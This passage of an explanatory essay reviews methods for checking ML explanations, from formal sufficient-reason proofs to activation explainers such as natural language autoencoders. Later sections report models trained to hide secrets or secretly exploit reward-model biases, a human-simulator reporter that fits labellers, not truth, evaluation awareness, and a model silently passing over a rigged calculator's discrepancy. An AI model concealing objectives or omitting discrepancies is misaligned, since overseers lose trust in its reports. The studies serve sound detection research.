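3. If it finds one or runs out of time, the system adds features from the ranking and checks again.
4. If no smaller set passes, the explanation is the full set, which is always sufficient because it leaves nothing to vary.
5. If a smaller set passes, the verifier tries to remove its features one at a time.

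A counterexample also shows which features to consider next, because at least one of the features it changed must be added to the set. For the proposal $\{x_2\}$ at $(1,1,0)$, the counterexample $(0,1,0)$ changes only $x_1$. Adding $x_1$ gives $\{x_1,x_2\}$, which passes, and removing $x_2$ leaves $\{x_1\}$.

The student's mistakes can make the search slower and the explanation longer, but they can't make the explanation incorrect. If the student ranks $x_1$ first, the first check succeeds. If it ranks $x_1$ last, two checks fail and the system returns all three features, which is still a correct explanation. Given time for the removal step, the system would then reduce this explanation to $\{x_1\}$.

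A good ranking can save a lot of computation. For an image of 784 pixels, trying to remove each pixel from the full set takes 784 checks, or almost ten hours at 45 seconds each. With a ranking, the system can look for the shortest sufficient list of top-ranked pixels by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. This works because a robustly sufficient set stays robustly sufficient when pixels are added. The search takes about ten checks, or under eight minutes, and the removal step then needs one more check for each pixel in the list.

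The proof applies to the verifier's copy of the model, so it covers the model in use only if both make the same decisions. Abolfadl's converted payment classifier showed that this is not always the case.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) tested a version of this procedure in which LIME and Anchors proposed the sets. Neither is a trained network, but the check doesn't depend on where a set comes from. The target models were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

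One of their examples is a model that classifies animals. It labels a pit viper a reptile, and Anchors explains this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad also has none of these, but the model labels it an amphibian. The repaired explanation is that the animal has no feathers, milk, fins or legs, but has a backbone and a tail. The model labels any animal with these six properties a reptile, whatever its other features.

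They then checked every distinct example in five datasets against all possible inputs, using models with 50 trees per class:

| Dataset | Features | Anchors explanations that failed | Average length before and after | Time to check | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 12 | 80.5% | 2.8 → 4.2 | 0.17 s | 0.41 s |
| Loans (Lending) | 9 | 3.0% | 1.3 → 1.4 | 0.05 s | 0.23 s |
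| Reoffending (Recidivism) | 15 | 99.4% | 3.3 → 6.0 | 0.11 s | 0.29 s |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 11 | 84.4% | 2.2 → 4.4 | 0.06 s | 0.12 s |
| Credit risk (German) | 21 | 99.7% | 2.2 → 9.0 | 1.33 s | 8.26 s |

LIME's explanations failed in 24 to 94 per cent of cases, even though the researchers had given it the number of features in a minimal sufficient reason.

These failure rates are high partly because the standard is strict. Anchors is designed to find rules that usually hold near the input, but here a single exception anywhere counted as a failure, even if its combination of features never occurs in practice. Still, making the explanations sufficient took fewer than three extra features on average for every dataset except German credit.

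The repair step in this study tries to remove the features outside the proposal first, so that more of the proposed features remain. It checks every feature once whatever the proposal, so a better proposal would change which features remain but would not save much time, whereas a better ranking would shorten the search through it.

### Networks trained to select sufficient features

Bassan and colleagues train a classifier that also outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each feature. They take the features that score at least 0.5 as the explanation, without checking each explanation. During training, the classifier also runs on a copy of each example with the other features altered. The loss penalizes classification errors, predictions that change on the altered copy, and large explanations.

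For images, the altered features came from an *adversarial attack*, which searches for small changes that make the classifier fail. It could change each pixel by at most 0.12. For text, the team replaced the other words with BERT's mask token or with random words. The table shows how often the selected features preserved the prediction in testing:

| Dataset | How the other features changed | Share of features selected | Prediction preserved | Change in accuracy (points) |
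|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | attack | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | attack | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | attack | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| IMDB | mask token | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
| IMDB | random words | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87 |
| SNLI | mask token | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32 |
| SNLI | random words | 53.7% | 95.4% | −0.61 |

The learned explainer produces an explanation in well under a second, while the search methods it was compared with took about two to four and a half minutes per ImageNet photograph. But its success rates are measured rather than proven, and nearly one in five of its ImageNet explanations failed the test, with no way for a user to tell which ones.

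Even the successes on images are not proofs, because the attack may have missed counterexamples, and the results suggest that it missed many. The search method SIS fixed only 0.15 per cent of the pixels for an ordinary ImageNet classifier, yet the prediction survived in 77 per cent of cases. Ordinary image classifiers usually fail under changes far smaller than 0.12, so a stronger attack would probably have lowered all these rates.

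The text results with random words have a different problem, which is that the selection may be partly arbitrary. On IMDB and SNLI, the classifier selected about half of the words. In an MNIST experiment, the selected share also settled at about half of the pixels when the pressure towards small sets was too weak. Bassan and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to the random starting values, which place about half of the features above the threshold.

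Success with one kind of filling is also weak evidence of success with another. The MNIST classifier in the table preserved its prediction in only 12 per cent of cases when the other pixels were all set to zero. The SNLI classifier trained with mask tokens preserved its prediction in 45 per cent of cases with random words.

This method can't explain an existing classifier, since it trains a new one that makes the decisions and selects the features. Joint training could also produce a code like the one L2X learned, because the mask tokens show the classifier which positions were selected.

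A verifier could check the selected features for each input, and the system could add more when the check failed. This would combine the trained selector's speed with a proof. The check is not yet feasible for the ImageNet model that Bassan and colleagues used, ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters. The networks in the next study have fewer than 300,000.

### Circuits proven over a region

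A *circuit* is a small part of a network that researchers offer as an explanation of how the whole network produces some behaviour. To find one, they remove components as long as the output stays close to the original. They remove a component by setting its output to a fixed value, often zero. Researchers usually test the circuit on sample inputs, so they don't know whether it matches the network on other inputs.

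In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (February 2026), Hadad, Katz and Bassan replace the sample test with a proof. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. A verifier then checks that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every image in a region. Each region includes every image whose pixel values all lie within a fixed radius of those in one of three test images.

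| Dataset | Components in the network | Radius | Average circuit size, sampled → proven | Sampled circuits that matched over the region | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 → 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 → 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 → 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 → 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 min |

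The MNIST layer sizes in the paper add up to 34 neurons, not 31. Each sampled circuit took less than half a second to find. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, so the main drawback of the guarantee was the extra time it required.

The sampled circuits have low success rates, but some of the failures may be slight. The search removes components until the difference in output is just within the tolerance, so even a tiny change to the image can make the difference exceed the tolerance.

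The regions are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the brightness levels of an ordinary digital image are about 0.004 apart, so a radius of 0.001 includes no ordinary digital image except the three test images. On MNIST, widening the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average circuit size to 28.8 neurons, almost the whole network, and the time to 28 minutes.

Even a small region can contain far more images than anyone could test. On the same scale, a radius of 0.01 allows at least three brightness levels for each of the 784 MNIST pixels, so the number of combinations has at least 375 digits. A proof covers all of them, but not a new photograph of the same traffic sign, which would differ from the old one by much more than the radius.

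The proof also covers only the stated property. In the main experiment on the three classification datasets, the circuit's score for the correct class had to stay within 2 of the full model's, or within 5 for traffic signs. A circuit could meet this requirement and still predict a different class. On MNIST, the proven circuits shrank to 12.0 neurons when the correct class only had to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, and grew to 28.1 when all ten class scores had to stay within 4. A claim that a circuit is "proven" therefore means little without the property, the tolerance and the radius.

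Proposing and checking is less straightforward for circuits, because adding a component to a working circuit can break it. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that outputs $x_2$. A component that outputs $x_2$ matches the network by itself. If the circuit also includes a component that outputs $x_1$ and combines the two with exclusive-or, the result is wrong whenever $x_1=1$. In the full network, other components cancel this effect. The researchers prove that adding components is safe if the guarantee covers a wide enough range of outputs for the removed components, not just zero.

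They acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, but expect their method to benefit as verifiers improve. The hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't rule this out, but they do make it unlikely that any verifier will be fast on every network. In these experiments, the verifier had 45 seconds per check. For 1 to 5 per cent of the sampled circuits, it could not determine in that time whether the circuit matched over the region. The team left those cases out of the success rates.

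### Formal explanations for prototype networks

A proof is much faster when it covers only the last and simplest part of a network. *Prototype networks* first turn an image into numerical descriptions of its parts. They compare these descriptions with prototypes, which are typical parts learned from the training images, and add up the weighted similarities to score each class. The usual explanation lists the ten or so most similar prototypes.

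Soria, Chihani and colleagues, in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, show that such lists are often insufficient. In their example, a network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity in the image | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
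| Neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor scores $10+30+7=47$ and the royal penguin scores $5+80+30=115$. If the explanation lists only the royal beak, it implies that the other similarities are at most 8. But an image with similarities of 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch also fits that description, and the emperor then scores 137, more than the royal penguin's 115.

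To check an explanation, the method gives every unlisted prototype the value that most favours the rival class. Suppose the explanation lists the royal beak at 8 and the neck patch at 3. Every other similarity is then between 0 and 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor beak and black back are at 3 and the yellow crests at 0. The emperor scores $30+30+21=81$ and the royal penguin $15+80=95$, so these two prototypes are sufficient. The neck patch is a feature of emperor penguins, but it belongs in the explanation because its low similarity limits the evidence for an emperor.

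This check is simple arithmetic and needs no solver. The method adds prototypes in order of similarity until the check passes. A more detailed version uses the distances between prototypes to narrow the possible values, then removes unneeded entries. One variant of this version needs so much computation that it did not finish within two days on some of the higher-resolution datasets.

The explanations can be very long. The simpler version needed an average of 9 prototypes for MNIST, 25 for car models, 41 for CIFAR-10, 239 for bird species and 897 for CIFAR-100. Misclassified images needed more. For cars, they needed 141 on average, compared with 12 for correctly classified images. Soria and colleagues concede that people can't interpret explanations of this length. They regard the length as a finding about prototype networks, whose short explanations leave out evidence that the decision depends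 on.

That only partly answers the objection that proven reasons are too long. The check allows every combination of similarities within the limits, including combinations that no image could produce, so some of the length may come from the check rather than the network. Restricting the check to realistic combinations would shorten the explanations, but it would require a definition of "realistic" precise enough for a proof.

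The guarantee also covers only what happens after the network has turned the image into numerical descriptions. It ensures that two images with the listed similarities get the same class, but it does not identify which pixels produced those similarities. The large network that computes them contains most of the complexity and remains unexplained.

### Checking an attribution

Attributions are harder to check than the claim that a set is sufficient, which a single counterexample can refute. No single run of the model can show that a Shapley value of 0.30 should be 0.20. An exact check generally requires recomputing the average over all subsets. Individual scores can be wrong even when their sum is correct.

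Sampling can test one score statistically, but it takes many runs of the model. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 1,500 runs are enough to estimate one feature's Shapley value to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Getting within 0.01 takes about 150,000 runs. Checking every score this way would often take more computation than the teacher used.

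A student's attribution can still guide the search for a sufficient reason, and the search can correct a misleading ranking. In the two-feature example of Létoffé and colleagues, the model outputs 1 whenever $x_1=1$, but at $(1,1)$ the exact Shapley values are 0 for $x_1$ and ¼ for $x_2$. A student that reproduced these values exactly would therefore propose $\{x_2\}$. The solver would find that the model outputs 1½ at $(0,1)$ instead of 1, so it would add $x_1$. It would then remove $x_2$ and return $\{x_1\}$, since $x_1=1$ alone fixes the output. The proof would cover this set but not the student's scores.

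## Language models trained to explain neural networks

The explanations discussed so far are lists of scores, short rules or sets of components. Other learned explainers write sentences, which can describe things that word scores can't, such as a chatbot treating its user as a native Russian speaker.

Most of these explainers describe activations. When a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. The explainer is another language model, often a fine-tuned copy of the model it explains. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder token, and researchers insert the activation at the placeholder's position. The explainer answers the question in words.

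Training an explainer requires correct answers, which nobody can read directly from the network's internal numbers. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, which introduces one such method, states that "we can't directly check whether an explanation is accurate". Developers therefore take their labels from another source, which limits what even a perfectly trained explainer can report.

### Labels from other interpretability methods

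*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used existing interpretability methods as teachers. One task was to describe *features*, which are directions in the space of activations. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation down into a few active features. It had found about 131,000 features in each layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Their labels came from Neuronpedia, a public database, and had been written by a language model based on texts that activate each feature.

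The explainer received a feature's direction and learned to produce its label. The team tested it on 1,550 new features, and also on complete activations and on differences between two activations, which have no labels. GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each description matched the label. The other measure used a *simulator*, a language model that reads a description and predicts where in a text the feature will be active. The simulator score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. All figures are out of 100:

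| Source of the description | Match with the label | Simulator, new features | Simulator, complete activations | Simulator, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained (best of five attempts) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
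| Neuronpedia's own label | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

The trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B easily beat the nearest training label, so it was doing more than looking up stored labels. It also scored slightly higher with the simulator than Neuronpedia's labels did, another case of a student model outperforming its training labels. For example, one feature responds to phrases like "rather than". Its label wrongly mentions technical terms about computation, while the explainer described phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. The team examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero. They attributed about 44 of the zeros to the label and about 27 to a clear error by the explainer. Most of the rest involved features that are almost never active.

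All the labels describe which texts activate a feature, not what the feature does to the model's output. Averaging them would not remove this limit, so even a perfect student would not explain the feature's effect on the output.

Fidelity is also harder to measure for sentences than for scores. A developer can subtract one list of scores from another, but matching the words in two sentences doesn't show whether they mean the same thing. For example, "the user trusts the assistant" and "the assistant trusts the user" contain the same words but make different claims. Researchers therefore rely on a judge model to compare meanings, and its mistakes affect the measured fidelity. When a person compared pairs of descriptions, their preference matched the judge's exactly in 64 of 100 cases and was the opposite in three.

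In the paper's other two tasks, the teacher was an experiment on the target model, Qwen3-8B. In *activation patching*, the researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. In the other task, the target was given a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict what the target would answer if the hint were removed. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the whole outcome correctly in 64 per cent of patching cases and 83 per cent of hint cases. The figures were 54 and 58 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same data, and 5 and 9 per cent for an untrained Qwen3-8B.

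These labels are exact because they record what the target model did. But a user could get the true answer to the hint question by running the target model once without the hint, which takes no more computation than asking the explainer. The result therefore matters more as evidence that a model can learn to report on its own workings than as a way to save computation.

Li and colleagues conclude that models have *privileged access* to themselves, meaning that a model learns to explain itself better than a different model does. But having similar activations seems to matter more than being the same model. The previous version, Llama-3-8B, described the features of Llama-3.1-8B just as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its instruction-tuned version matched the labels better than Gemma-2-9B itself, by 57 to 43.

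### Labels from the text and tests with planted facts

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) aimed to build an explainer that can answer any question about an activation. They trained it on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the explainer answered questions about a chatbot's instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received.

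Here the teacher is the text that the target model was reading, because every answer comes from that text or from known facts about it. An oracle could therefore do well by recovering the text from the activation and answering as any reader would, which earlier researchers called *text inversion*. Its answers would then reveal nothing about what the target model does with the text.

The main tests used facts that appear nowhere in the text. The researchers took models that had been separately trained to hold a secret, and questioned an oracle trained only on activations from the original model. In the Taboo test, each of 20 models gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, models followed hidden instructions written in code, and the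 oracle identified the instructions in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent. In two of three such tests, the oracle matched or beat the best methods that only question the model.

For a test called PersonaQA, the researchers trained models on six facts about each of 100 invented people and then showed them only a name. Oracles for the open models identified facts such as the person's favourite food about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained oracles. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The models themselves answered questions about these facts correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, but the activations given to the oracles may not have contained the facts.

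These results are good evidence against pure text inversion, but most answers on Taboo and PersonaQA were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) retrained an oracle on short texts and asked it about each text's gist and details. It answered 99.9 per cent of the questions but scored an average of 0.42 out of 1.

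Zhao and colleagues point out that a wrong answer from an oracle is hard to diagnose, because the activation may have lacked the information or the oracle may have failed to use it. They use one model to reconstruct the text from the activation and another to answer questions from the reconstruction alone, which a person can also read. After several rounds of training on a reward for recovering gist, details and names, the method scored 0.61 and invented patient names in clinical summaries far less often. But the share of highly repetitive reconstructions rose from under 1 per cent to 28 per cent. Because its explicit goal is text inversion, the method also can't reveal a plan or belief that the text doesn't contain.

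Researchers at Transluce, a research organisation, have used the target model's behaviour as the teacher. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained explainers to predict that behaviour from the model's activations. According to the paper's conference abstract, an encoder compresses the activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions using only that list. In a forum post, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, the developers suggest that such an assistant would probably be superhuman at understanding one particular model. Behaviour supplies almost unlimited labels, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the listed concepts caused the behaviour.

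### Reconstruction instead of labels

A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, needs no label for each explanation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together at Anthropic. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs. The verbalizer earns more reward the closer the reconstruction $\hat h(z)$ from its text $z$ comes to the activation $h$:

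$$r(h,z)=-\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2 .$$

After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations. The explanations also became more informative. For example, a grader shown only the explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations classified the underlying texts correctly 86 per cent of the time, up from 83.

Training still starts with a teacher, because without one the verbalizer produced nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each one. It did not see the activations, so its summaries are guesses based on the text. The verbalizer first learned to produce these summaries, and it kept their style throughout.

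The reward has a blind spot, which Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, demonstrate with four equally likely activations: $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. If the reconstruction must also have length 1, the lowest possible average squared error is

$$2-2\lVert\mu\rVert,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. With no explanation, the average is $(0,0)$ and the error is 2. An explanation that means "horizontal" leaves $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Their average is still $(0,0)$, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gains nothing from a true and useful statement. An explanation that leaves $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ also rules out half the possibilities, but it lowers the error to about 0.59.

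### Invented details

NLA explanations contain many false statements. One text that Lek and colleagues used gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The invented surnames are false but resemble the real one, so they could still help the reconstructor, which may be why training did not remove them.

The team split explanations into claims and had a judge model compare each with the text. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of claims. Some of these claims may still be true of the model, since a correct statement about the word it will write next would also lack support in the text, but this does not account for the invented names.

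The same explanations were informative. The team wrote questions that had opposite answers for two closely related texts, and tested each question with the explanation of the right text and with the explanation of the other. Within a few hundred training steps, the right text's explanation typically made the correct answer 3 to 11 times as probable as the other explanation did. Explanations can therefore help a reader identify a text even when most of their individual claims are unreliable.

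Researchers disagree about whether training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for Claude models. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models, judges and definitions, so both could be right. Neither team found that explainers made fewer such claims as reconstruction improved.

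Lek and colleagues also replaced the reward with one that does not miss cases like "horizontal". The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78–84 per cent to 61–73 per cent, while usefulness stayed similar. They add that the new reward still doesn't require claims to be true.

They also cite a July 2026 study by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but differed in how plausible their explanations were. A developer could not have decided which NLA to trust from the reconstruction score alone.

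### Direct translators and human simulators

Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a more general form of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. To predict well, it keeps track of what happens to the diamond. Researchers train a *reporter*, which reads the system's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Its training answers come from people who watch the video.

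Training could produce two very different reporters. A *direct translator* puts what the system has worked out about the vault into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer:

| Event | Video shows | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | empty stand | no | no | no |
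| A thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera | diamond | yes | no | yes |

If the training data contain only events like the first two, both reporters fit every label, and more tests on such events can't distinguish them. If the data also include some events like the last one with the wrong label, the human simulator fits better. Unlike the student that reversed its scores on untested reviews, a human simulator could well result from ordinary training, because the loss rewards predicting what labellers will say.

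Text inversion is the nearest equivalent for activation explainers. NLA training uses no human labels after the start, but it doesn't rule out this shortcut. The input text determines the activation, and the reconstructor begins as a copy of the target model's early layers, so a verbalizer that copied out the whole text could earn close to the maximum reward without explaining anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise this risk. They report some quoting and note that many of their texts are too long for the verbalizer to copy in full.

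Planted facts can separate the two kinds of explainer, provided the explainer's weights don't already contain the fact. The Taboo and PersonaQA oracles met this condition because they came from models without the secrets. One of Anthropic's tests may not have met it. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. The target secretly exploited those biases. The NLA's explanations sometimes named the study, although the NLA's training texts never mentioned it. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so the information might have come from its own weights instead of the activation.

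The most interesting cases often have no labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied whether Claude Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested when it doesn't say so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA flagged this belief in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. Nobody can observe the belief directly, so the team checked whether the NLA's readings changed in the expected direction, and they did. Readings were higher on evaluations than on ordinary use, and equal or lower after the team made the prompts more realistic. Readings also rose when the team added a vector for "being tested" to the activations, and fell when the team subtracted it.

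An explainer that only guessed from context would probably pass the same checks, because evaluations look different from ordinary use and realistic prompts give fewer clues. The added vector came from the activations for a prompt that told the model it was being tested, so an explainer that recovers text might report that message regardless of what the model believed. The NLA flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, as one would expect from an explainer that reacts to the topic. The developers speculate, however, that a verbalizer given a single activation has less material for such guesses than a model that reads the whole transcript.

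### Whether self-explanations help an observer

A model's behaviour can partly make up for the missing labels. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its own answer helps an observer predict its other answers. They asked 18 language models to answer and explain themselves, without training explainers or looking at activations. No teacher was involved, and each explanation was judged by the target model's later answers.

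In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer, which is another language model, then sees a second patient who differs in at most two characteristics and predicts the first model's answer, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}} .$$

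If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the score is $6/20$, or 30 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, the models scored between 11 and 37 per cent.

A plausible story about the answer might help an observer even if it had nothing to do with the model's own reasons. So Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations by other models that had given the same answer, a control similar to the one Stanton and colleagues used for distillation. These explanations helped less, even when the other models were stronger. This difference is more convincing evidence of privileged access than the improvement alone.

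The explanations were sometimes badly wrong. After reading them, all five observers made the wrong prediction for 5 to 15 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

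The method works because the observer's prediction can be checked, but it covers only behaviour on similar inputs. An explanation could also lead to good predictions by naming a factor that usually accompanies the real one. Lek and colleagues cite an August 2026 study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues that applies a similar test to NLAs and other tools, to see whether they give an observer useful information that the original text does not already reveal.

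### Explanations as hypotheses

Developers of these explainers generally treat the output as needing verification. Li and colleagues write that in high-stakes cases users must always validate the output with more rigorous techniques. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLA explanations to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

In their best example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This suggested that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and the team later found such examples. The finding doesn't depend on the NLA's explanations being faithful, because the examples can be checked directly in the training data.

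In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this.

The team also tested an explanation by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the explanation mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that the reconstructed direction affects the output, but it doesn't confirm the explanation's other claims.

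The developers offer rules of thumb for judging claims that nobody has tested. Broad themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The developers derived these rules from claims about the text, which a judge can check. They can only assume that the rules also hold for claims about what the model is computing.

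Treating explanations as hypotheses answers the objection that they are unreliable, provided a test exists and the user runs it. An NLA's purpose is then to suggest things that nobody had thought to look for, whereas the student models of Integrated Gradients make a known calculation faster. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which its developers consider impractical for transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens.

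Independent tests catch false claims but not omissions. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer when tempted to, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested more often than the NLA's explanations mentioned this suspicion. The team had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but explanations of the tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either. In the audit of the model with the hidden objective, explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the reward model behind them.

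## Which uses tolerate approximation and which need guarantees

Schwarzenberg and colleagues rule out learned explainers for critical cases but consider them suitable for a search engine that runs on a neural network. An explainer could show users which words in their query were probably relevant to the model's output, and errors in these hints would be tolerable. The researchers also expect that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could lead some services to explain every output, which would make explanations that take little compute very attractive. But people have a legal right to an explanation mainly when a decision affects them seriously, so much of the demand for learned explainers may come from uses that cannot tolerate their errors.

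### What makes an error tolerable

The most obvious consideration is how much harm one wrong explanation would do. That depends partly on whether anyone can check the explanation before acting on it, since a mistake caught in time may waste only a few minutes. Such a check requires running the target model or finding independent evidence, because judging whether an explanation looks sensible tests only its plausibility.

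It also matters whether the user combines many explanations or relies on one. Errors in a few explanations barely change a total over thousands, but someone who receives a single explanation gets no benefit from the accuracy of the others.

Test results stop applying if the inputs change, whether gradually or because somebody chooses them. A fraudster, for example, could look for payments that the student explains badly. The provider may also have an interest in the outcome. Students with the same test score can give different explanations, so a lender could train several and use the one whose reasons look least embarrassing.

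Finally, users rely on different properties of the scores. Someone who wants to know which word mattered most can ignore small errors, while someone who adds the scores up cannot.

| | Search highlights | Debugging across a dataset | Reading one scan | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one wrong explanation | a few seconds | almost none | possibly a wrong diagnosis | wasted effort, an uncorrected mistake or hidden discrimination |
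| Check before acting | the user rewords the query | the developer changes the feature and reruns the model | the clinician can judge the scan but not the model's reasons | the lender can check, the applicant can't |
| Use of the explanations | one at a time | combined | one at a time | one at a time |
| Changes and interests | new queries every day | fixed dataset | new scanners and patients | economic changes, and a lender with an interest in the reasons |
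| Property that matters | the most important words | how common a pattern is | whether the model used medical evidence | the main reasons for refusal |

Search highlights tolerate errors even though queries change constantly. If a search for "python care" returns programming pages and the explainer highlights "python", the user might add "snake". If the highlight was wrong, the user will see that from the new results.

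The scan is a harder case. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who uses an explanation to decide whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Suppose the model reacted to a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray, but the student highlights a shadow on the lung. The explanation looks sensible, so the clinician trusts the diagnosis more than she should. Her medical expertise lets her judge whether the shadow is relevant to the diagnosis, but not whether the model used it.

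An explanation that only suggests where to look is less risky because the clinician judges the highlighted area herself, though she might look less carefully at the rest of the scan. For the riskier use, the hospital could run the slow teacher on each scan, which removes the imitation error but not the teacher's own error. It could also test whether the model relies on the marker by covering the marker and running the model again.

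### The same error rate in debugging and lending

Suppose a developer has 10,000 misclassified photographs and wants to know how often a watermark misled the classifier. The student names the wrong feature for 100 of them, or 1 per cent. If the watermark was responsible in 3,000 cases, the student's count will be between 2,900 and 3,100, even if all the errors raise the count or all lower it. The developer would investigate the watermark if the count fell anywhere in that range, and could confirm the problem by removing watermarks and running the classifier again.

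But a 1 per cent error rate is harmless only for patterns that occur in much more than 1 per cent of cases. If the watermark was responsible in only 50 cases, the student's count could be anywhere from 0 to 150.

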